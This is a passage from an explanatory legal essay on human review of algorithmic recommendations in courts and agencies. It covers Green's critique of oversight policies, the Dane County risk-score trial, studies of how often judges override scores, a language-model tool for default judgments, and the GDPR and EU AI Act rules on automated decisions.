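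The statute and the rules together treat the man in jail inconsistently. If the judge had used an approved AI tool to summarise his file, the judge would have had to verify that the summary was complete, and should have found the hospital records. A conventional risk score is not generative AI, so a judge who follows one has no such duty under these rules. The court enforces the rules as it does its conduct rules for employees, so a breach might lead to discipline, but the rules do not give the defendant a ground of appeal.

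### Green's survey of oversight policies

Virginia's choices follow a common pattern. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan sorts 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies into three groups by their central idea. Virginia's texts fit these groups roughly as follows.

| Green's groups, from least to most demanding | Number of policies | Closest Virginia text |
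|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions, as European law does | 20 | The bill as passed by the House, then by both houses |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | The enacted law |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The bill as introduced |

The enacted law belongs in Green's middle group because it resembles a Canadian directive that Green places there, which requires human intervention and a final decision by a human. The governor's amendment therefore moved the bill up a level in Green's ranking. But a judge who spends one minute on a recommendation is even less likely to violate the enacted law than the "sole basis" text, so the ranking is a poor guide to how much a particular statute demands.

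The bill as introduced did not use the word "meaningful". Green finds that policies in the most demanding group suggest that, for review to be meaningful, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. The ability to disagree was the only one of these that Hayes's draft clearly provided for, though a "qualified" reviewer might also have needed to understand the tool.

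### Does a duty to review make bad tools acceptable?

Green argues that all three kinds of policy fail because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and told to verify the output. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. When judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some of this evidence comes from studies of judges at work, including judges who used Virginia's sentencing tool.

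His more original claim is that oversight rules do harm by making faulty tools look safe. An agency can promote a program as more accurate than its staff, then point to the staff when someone questions the program. If the program fails, the employee who used it takes the blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

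Loomis is Green's main legal example. He considers the ruling circular because the court praised risk scores for improving sentences, then upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had not changed it. He argues that there is no reason to use scores if they may not change decisions. If the court doubted the quality of COMPAS, he says, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved.

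The criticism applies more to how the court decided Loomis's own case than to its general rule. The court also allowed judges to use scores to identify low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison and to set conditions of supervision. A score can properly affect those choices without being the only reason for them. But the court gave no method for telling whether a score had influenced a judge too much, and in Loomis's case it accepted the judge's own word that the score had not.

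Virginia's enacted law is open to the same objection. It sets no standard of accuracy and doesn't require anyone to test a tool before a court adopts it. A court could use a badly flawed tool and still comply, as long as its judges made the final decisions.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a written report. Some uses would be prohibited, and for the rest the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the agency can rely mainly on software if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide alone by default, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their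 decisions.

The agency would also have to test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would need a plan to monitor the officials' decisions afterwards. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. One of Green's models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

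This would have forced a Virginia court to ask whether the program's risk scores help judges make better bail decisions, but it would not necessarily have helped the man in jail. Even a well-tested program may record a missed court date without the reason for it, and no council reviewing the program would see his hospital records. Catching this kind of error requires someone to read his file, unlike Michigan's averaging error, which required a check of the rule itself. Green's proposal allows for such a reader, because it would leave decisions that require discretion, such as bail, wholly or mainly to humans. Green objects to treating the judge's presence as proof that the score is safe to use.

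The arguments for review that rest on authority and responsibility do not depend on accuracy. Green would presumably reply that they make the judge a scapegoat, and that objection is fair if the court allows only one minute for each score.

Some of the evidence on review is favorable. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation can also improve results. Green accepts that better forms of review may exist, but doubts that they can solve the whole problem.

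His own remedy also needs evidence. Council members can approve a report they have barely read, just as a judge can approve a score. The Cambridge ordinance shows that a city can require public approval, but not that such approval keeps bad tools out. Monitoring after adoption would provide a further check. Hayes's first draft would have helped by requiring written records, which researchers could have used to find out how often judges accepted scores and why. The enacted law does not require these records.

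## The Dane County trial: what judges do with a risk score they may overrule

Researchers working with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to measure how judges use a risk score. It was apparently the first such trial on real court decisions. Officials saw the score in about half of their cases and could overrule it. The score changed some of their decisions, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved them.

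### The hearing and the score

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, the defendant appears before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who sets the terms of release while the case is pending. The commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court before release. This choice does not fully determine who goes free. Some defendants pay the bail, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration or another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

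The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score for this hearing. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. It uses nine factors, mainly prior convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and sex play no direct part. The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from one to six, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The PSA's method is public, unlike the weights COMPAS gave to Loomis's answers.

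*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial assigned cases. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

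In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or time in the area. The PSA used none of this, so a commissioner could have good reasons to disagree with it.

The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first twelve months, one for each person arrested. They followed each person for a year and recorded any missed court date, new crime or new violent crime.

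### How far the score moved decisions

Court staff calculated the PSA even when the commissioner would not see it, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could compare every decision with the recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail imposed, PSA not shown | Cash bail imposed, PSA shown |
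|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA in 75.5% of the cases in which they saw it and 69.9% of the cases in which they did not. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, though the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that commissioners who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but the counts show that this is the figure for cases in which they did not see it.

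A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool influences judges. To measure the tool's influence, a court needs cases in which the judge decides without it.

Commissioners with the printout imposed cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it didn't, so the total amount of cash bail barely changed.

They still overrode the PSA in 232 of 948 cases, about a quarter. They were more lenient than the recommendation in 162 of these cases and harsher in 70, the opposite of the pattern in Green's survey.

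A local hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin suggests that a score may matter most in close cases. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

### What a defendant on cash bail would have done

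To judge whether a bail decision was right, researchers need to know how the defendant would behave on a signature bond. They can observe this if the commissioner grants one, but not if the commissioner sets cash bail instead. A man who stays in jail until his trial does not miss court, but he might have attended anyway if released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

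Researchers can't assume that people on cash bail would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the commissioner may have set bail based on something the score leaves out, such as violence described in the police officer's statement.

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and these cases appear in the records. The other is needless bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it. Researchers cannot tell from the records how common needless bail was, but they can use the trial to estimate whether it became more or less common when commissioners saw the PSA.

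The random assignment makes this possible. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, in which case the researchers see them behave, or needless bail. If the first share falls by one percentage point, the second must have risen by one point:

change in needless bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who behave)

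In Imai and colleagues' early counts of missed court dates, 51.6% of defendants received a signature bond and attended court without the PSA. With the PSA, 51.1% did, so needless bail rose by about half a point. The share who received a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. Together, the two kinds of error rose by less than one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with updated data and adjusted for differences in the defendants' age, sex, race and criminal record. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of error for any of the three outcomes. The PSA may still have affected accuracy. The early counts alone have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which could hide a modest improvement. The adjustments should narrow this margin, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates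 as relatively precise.

The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. The official in the PBS Wisconsin report mentioned the PSA in open court, so some defendants probably knew about it. This would violate the assumption only if hearing about the score changed how they behaved afterwards.

### If the score had decided alone

The PSA alone did not set bail for any group in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how it would have performed, because following it would change the result only where it disagreed with the commissioner. Among the cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail in 195 where the commissioner granted a signature bond, and the researchers know how those defendants behaved. In another 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner required cash bail, so how those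 defendants would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown.

Assuming, in the PSA's favour, that all 89 would have behaved on a signature bond, the PSA would still have caused more needless bail than the commissioners if more than 89 of the 195 behaved. It would have made more errors overall if at least 143 of the 195, or about 73%, behaved. A share that high is likely when the measure is violent crime, which few released people commit, but less certain when it is missed court dates. The full calculation narrows the range by also using the other half of the trial and the defendants' characteristics.

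An analysis of the Dane County trial showed that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judges imposed, particularly for non-white defendants. Its total error rate was clearly higher for violent crime, and it did not reliably identify more of the defendants who would misbehave.

Deciding which errors matter more requires a value judgment, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a range of weights. For violent crime, the commissioners did better than the PSA as long as needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. For missed court dates, needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below these weights the results were inconclusive, and no weight they tried favoured the PSA. They also looked for cases in which a commissioner should see the PSA, and found only those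 with high scores and a violence flag. Showing it only in those cases would have cut errors by just one percentage point.

The researchers tested Llama 3, an open language model, in the same way. They gave it the PSA's inputs and told it to act as a Dane County judge, and it too imposed more needless bail than the commissioners did. But it was not given the police officer's statement or the lawyers' arguments, and much stronger models have since appeared.

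Other algorithms may do better than the PSA. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, trained a machine-learning model on bail cases. They used the random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges to deal with selective labels. In simulations, their model could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. No judge used the model, so the study does not show what would happen if judges could overrule it.

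### Why the outcomes stayed the same

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report, which covered the whole trial. It confirms that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants whom the PSA rated five out of six for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

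Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA was bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Pretrial scores are generally only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six of them, including the PSA, which found that they ranked a defendant who misbehaved as riskier than one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

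The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If so, even a perfect score that commissioners always followed would have prevented little crime. The trial is therefore better evidence of how far officials follow a score than of how much careful review could help.

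Dane County ran an unusually good test of the kind Green recommends, but expanded its use of the PSA before it had the full results. According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, from 3 January 2020 the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report appeared four years later. Commissioners may use the scores but need not follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

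### Who overrides well

Three other studies, all of which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, help explain what people do with a score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia; Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied bail judges; and Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) ran a laboratory experiment.

| Study | Who decided | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
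| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges with a sentencing score introduced in 2003 | Actual sentences with those the tool recommended | Judges overrode the tool often, and its influence fell over time |
| Angelova, Dobbie and Yang | 62 judges who decided on pretrial release | Judges' overrides with the tool's recommendations | Some judges outperformed the tool, others did worse |
| Green and Chen | Participants who predicted defendants' behaviour | People with the score, people without it and the score alone | The score made people more accurate, but the score alone did better still |

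Virginia wanted its score to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assume that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, an assumption the Dane County method does not require.

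Their study also shows a drawback of letting judges override the score. Judges departed from the score in favour of some groups, depending on age, marital status and employment, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences than would be expected from the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias may explain this. A count of overrides doesn't show whether judges are correcting the score's mistakes or adding their own prejudice.

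Angelova and colleagues come closest to separating good overrides from bad ones. They collected facts from the case files that the tool did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and the defendant's address. The judges who beat the tool were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Those who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of misbehavior. The evidence is only suggestive because there were just 62 judges. It does fit the woman's benefit appeal, where a good reviewer would have noticed the consultant's letter, and simply disagreeing with the software more often would not have helped her.

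Participants in Green and Chen's experiment were not as accurate as the score, so they cannot have simply copied it. The score also affected their predictions differently for Black and white high-risk defendants. In another experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

### Do judges rely too much on scores?

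Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They point to the small effect in Dane County, the high rate of overrides in several studies and the declining influence of Virginia's score. They think this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. Green, whose survey relies partly on experiments, is more worried.

The papers partly disagree because they measure different things. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mainly measure how much scores change decisions on average. A small average effect can hide automation bias, because a judge might ignore good advice in some cases and follow bad advice in others.

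Commissioners in Dane County followed the PSA more often once they saw it, but their decisions got no more accurate. If the score sorted defendants by risk as poorly as Danser and colleagues suspect, commissioners may have given it too much weight, even though its influence was modest. The overrides don't prove that commissioners reviewed cases carefully, because an official can ignore the score without reading the rest of the file.

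Still, the judges in the trial came nowhere near the wholesale approval that critics fear, and studies of real courts are better evidence about judges than experiments on laboratory volunteers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are probably right about this kind of score in this kind of hearing. They acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States, and that their search was not exhaustive.

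Differences in setting probably explain much of the remaining gap between the courts and the laboratory. Commissioners have experience, a legal duty to decide and information the score lacks. Participants in experiments often see only the facts the algorithm uses, so they have less reason to disagree with it. Their task is also only to predict what a defendant will do, whereas a judge may believe a high score and still think jail would be unjust.

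Workload may also affect whether judges follow a recommendation. A commissioner can hear the lawyers and look at the PSA printout in the same short hearing, so ignoring the PSA takes no extra time. At Brazil's STJ, a justice who distrusts a draft has to find time to open the case file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, but none of the court studies they discuss varied it experimentally.

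Commissioners might also follow the PSA more now that they see it in every eligible case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model that assumes judges respond more to recommendations the more often they see them. If that assumption is right, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases will underestimate its effect. The effect might also shrink over time, as it did in Virginia.

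### When a language model makes the recommendation

Unlike a score, a language model's recommendation can come with an explanation and quotations from the file, which changes what the reviewer has to do. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 66 law students, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

When a creditor sues someone who never responds, the court may issue a default judgment. Nobody argues the defendant's side, so the court's own check is the main protection against a bad claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should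 have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and reduced the amount in 10%, and that in 32% the creditor should have corrected an error first.

Their tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. It searches the file for relevant quotations and confirms that each one appears there before recommending "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted pages.

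After 80 minutes of training, the students each reviewed twelve cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the tool had judged correctly, a pattern consistent with over-reliance.

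The experiment also directly measured whether review improves on the tool, which the Dane County trial could not do. For six of the seven requirements, review met the error condition because the students fixed more of the tool's mistakes than they added. They were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone. On the debtor's address, for example, the error rate fell from 11% to 8%. For the seventh requirement, whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, review lowered accuracy by about two points. These differences are small, and Worledge and colleagues did not show them to be statistically significant.

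Much of the improvement over unassisted students came from fewer false alarms about valid claims. Stopping invalid claims matters more to an absent defendant, but only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to bar judgment. Students with the tool rejected nine of these and those without it rejected eight, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

The results may also be less favourable in a real court. The students had an explicit checklist and more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys. The court had granted judgment in all 92 incoming requests that the researchers sampled, although six had a defect that should have prevented it. Reviewers who are used to spending four minutes on a case and granting almost every request might miss more of the tool's mistakes than the students did. But they also have more experience, and the tool could help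 them find defects they now overlook.

Earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues summarise mostly measured efficiency. In a study with 59 participants, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 for drafting assignments and found large time savings but little change in quality. In a test with four lawyers, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model that checks dataset licences saved time, but they did not measure accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) compared two aids for reading legal complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. An advantage of highlighting is that the reader still looks at the original document.

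None of these experiments gave a judge a complete draft ruling to sign, so the findings about scores apply only partly to drafts. Dane County's commissioners heard the lawyers and had the police officer's statement whether or not they saw the PSA. A judge who starts from a draft may know nothing about the case except what the draft contains. The PSA's small influence is therefore weak evidence that judges would resist a bad draft.

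The reasons in a draft could make this worse. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that helped people check the evidence made them rely less on wrong ones. Quotations from the file should therefore help, but they let a judge check only what the software found. The software in the woman's appeal could not have quoted a letter it could not read. The Los Angeles tool has some protection against this because it works through a list of requirements and needs positive evidence for each, so a missing document should lead to a "not satisfied", but there is no such list for an appeal that can raise any argument.

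The design of the Dane County trial would carry over more easily than its results. A court could give judges the software's draft only in even-numbered cases and compare the rulings. Such a trial would also largely avoid the selective-labels problem, because the right answer usually depends on the file and not on what a defendant does later. A blind check like the one suggested for the STJ could establish that answer. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students assess each file independently and used the majority view. The students' answers matched 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the requirement. Agreement would probably be lower on appeals about disputed points of law, where experts may not share a single right answer to measure a judge's errors against.

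## The European Union: when a recommendation already counts as a decision

Dane County's commissioners were still the legal decision-makers when they followed the risk score. In the European Union, a score can itself count as a decision if people follow it closely enough. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score was an automated decision because banks refused almost everyone who scored too low. The main duties for courts under the EU's law on AI systems begin in December 2027, and an Italian statute reserves judicial decisions to judges.

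### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU, including companies, courts and agencies, handle personal data. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit-score judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), quotes Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict such things as a person's health, reliability or behaviour.

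The article has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented

Courts and agencies can rarely rely on the exceptions for contract or consent. A benefit claimant has no contract with the agency, and her consent would hardly be voluntary when the agency controls her income. Courts and agencies therefore need a law that authorises the automation, such as the specific provision that Germany requires for fully automated administrative acts.

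An organisation that relies on contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights and require measures against errors and discrimination.

This right to human intervention is weaker than human review of a recommendation, because the machine's decision can take effect before the person affected has to request a review. A state could pass a law that lets software refuse disability benefits, as long as claimants could have a human reconsider the refusal. Medical letters like those in the invented case have extra protection, because Article 22 bars automated decisions based on health data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest.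 In both cases, suitable safeguards must be in place.

Before 2023, scholars disagreed about whether Article 22 bans such decisions or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that the answer has far-reaching consequences for companies and public authorities. If people only had a right to object, an agency could automate its decisions until someone complained. The CJEU settled the question by holding that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it. Many of the people whom Michigan's software accused of fraud never saw its questionnaires, so a protection they had to claim would have done little for them.

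### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its score is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the others did. Loomis objected to the same kind of reasoning in COMPAS.

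The judgment calls the claimant OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

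In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 by working through the three conditions in Article 22:

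1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but Article 22 also covers acts that affect someone significantly without changing their legal position. The Court therefore read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated, so nobody disputed this.
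3. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score is too low. The CJEU held that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly.

The score was therefore a decision in its own right, even before anyone with the power to decide had adopted it.

The Court also reasoned that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave the applicant without an explanation. People can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision only from the organisation that took it. If the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

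After the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid one, because the relevant section regulates how others use a score, not how a company produces it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden on this point.

### A signature after the score

Someone at the bank may well have approved the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that this made no difference, because the people involved followed the score for almost all credit decisions. That describes the result fairly, but the Court treated the decision as made earlier, when SCHUFA calculated the score. No human took part in that step, and later approval at the bank could not change that. The Court did not examine what bank staff did or whether they were careless.

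An organisation can therefore no longer assume that Article 22 doesn't apply to a process just because an employee is involved at the end. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Since SCHUFA, the step in which the human took part has also mattered.

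Article 22 can also apply when the person who signs has no real influence on the result, because the final decision is then itself solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities took this view in joint guidelines in 2018, and the United Kingdom has since written a test of meaningful involvement into its own law. To use this argument, a petitioner needs evidence of what the official did, which the Morgan litigation showed is hard to get. The SCHUFA argument instead requires evidence of how often people with a bad score lose, which an agency could work out from its records.

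But a high rate of following does not reliably show that review is nominal. The invented tribunal received 8,200 recommendations to reject an appeal, of which 200 were wrong. Judges who signed everything unread would follow 100% of them, judges who caught half of the mistakes would follow 98.8%, and perfect judges would follow 97.6%. All of these judges would follow the software's recommendation to reject "in almost all cases". If that alone made the recommendation a decision, a tribunal with an accurate tool could breach Article 22 however carefully its judges worked.

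A better reading is that a recommendation counts as a decision only if it causes the result. The CJEU wrote that the score played a "determining role" in granting credit. Judges who reach the same answer as the recommendation from the evidence in the file have not drawn strongly on it. To prove this, a tribunal would need to compare their rulings with rulings that judges made without the software, as the Dane County trial did.

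### How far the ruling reaches courts and agencies

An agency most resembles the bank when another body supplies the score. Suppose a national data office rates benefit claimants' risk of fraud, and local offices stop payments to nearly everyone with a high rating. The data office is then in SCHUFA's position and would need a law authorising its scoring. The local offices could not answer the claim by pointing to the officials who signed the letters.

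It is less certain that a score counts as a decision if one agency both runs the software and decides. That agency can explain the score, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise. The broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties, but the Court's warning about evasion concerned a case with three. Michigan's agency would have trouble whether or not the score counts as a decision, because its staff added so little that even the findings they made might well count as solely automated.

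The GDPR does not cover bail and sentencing scores, because a separate EU directive governs personal data in policing and criminal justice. Article 11 of that directive similarly bans solely automated decisions, except those that the law authorises. The Court of Justice did not interpret Article 11 in SCHUFA, but a defendant could argue that the same reasoning applies.

It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a draft judgment. A credit score predicts what a person will do, whereas a draft may mostly interpret a statute. Article 22 isn't limited to profiling, so it could still apply, but the Court has not said when a proposed legal conclusion becomes a decision.

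Article 22 is also harder to enforce against courts. To protect judicial independence, the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in a judicial capacity. A petitioner would probably have to raise Article 22 on appeal, and the GDPR does not specify that a ruling that breaches the article is void.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles a product-safety law. It places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems.

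Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. One entry covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular set of facts. Software that recommends dismissing an appeal fits this description. Other entries cover most credit scoring and tools that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption applies if the system is intended only to:

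- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

The AI Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. In SCHUFA, the Court refused to treat a score as merely preparatory. The AI Act is consistent with this, because a system whose use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

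Summaries are harder to classify. A provider could call a two-page digest of a medical history preparatory, since the judge still makes the assessment. But if the digest omits the consultant's letter, that omission may decide the woman's appeal. The wording of Article 6(3) suggests that a system qualifies if it meets any one of the four descriptions, but the preamble justifies the preparatory category because such tasks have very little effect on the later assessment. A summary that a judge reads instead of the file does not fit that justification.

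The provider makes this classification itself and must document it. Like Brazil's courts, it has an interest in choosing the lower category.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
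- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The first of these could have saved the woman's appeal. A provider that took it seriously would tell the tribunal that the software cannot read poor scans, and make the software report each page it failed to read. The judge would then know that the draft did not take the letter into account.

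The remaining abilities have an effect only if judges use them. A judge who could reject every draft but has never rejected one may still have a tool that fully complies with Article 14. The Act also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum, so it is unclear how much time a court as busy as Brazil's STJ would have to give its judges.

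The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest, given Green's evidence that training does not remove the bias. A warning on the screen may satisfy the provider's duty without changing what the judge does.

Article 14(5) requires at least two people to confirm a result from remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The requirement does not cover other AI systems, so one judge is enough to review a recommended ruling.

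Recital 61, a paragraph in the preamble, states that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. None of the Act's articles, including its list of prohibited uses, expressly bans software from deciding cases, and the entry in Annex III covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority. A state that wanted software to decide small claims would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to a fair trial.

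The recital also excludes purely administrative tools from the high-risk class if they do not affect the outcome of individual cases. Software that removes names from published judgments is one example.

The AI Act gives the petitioner some rights of her own. A deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. On this point the European rule is stronger than Brazil's.

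### The timetable and the proposals to change Article 22

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted an amending law on 29 June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

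Some tools that courts already use will have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, unless the design changed significantly before then. A court therefore has an incentive to install its software before the duties begin.

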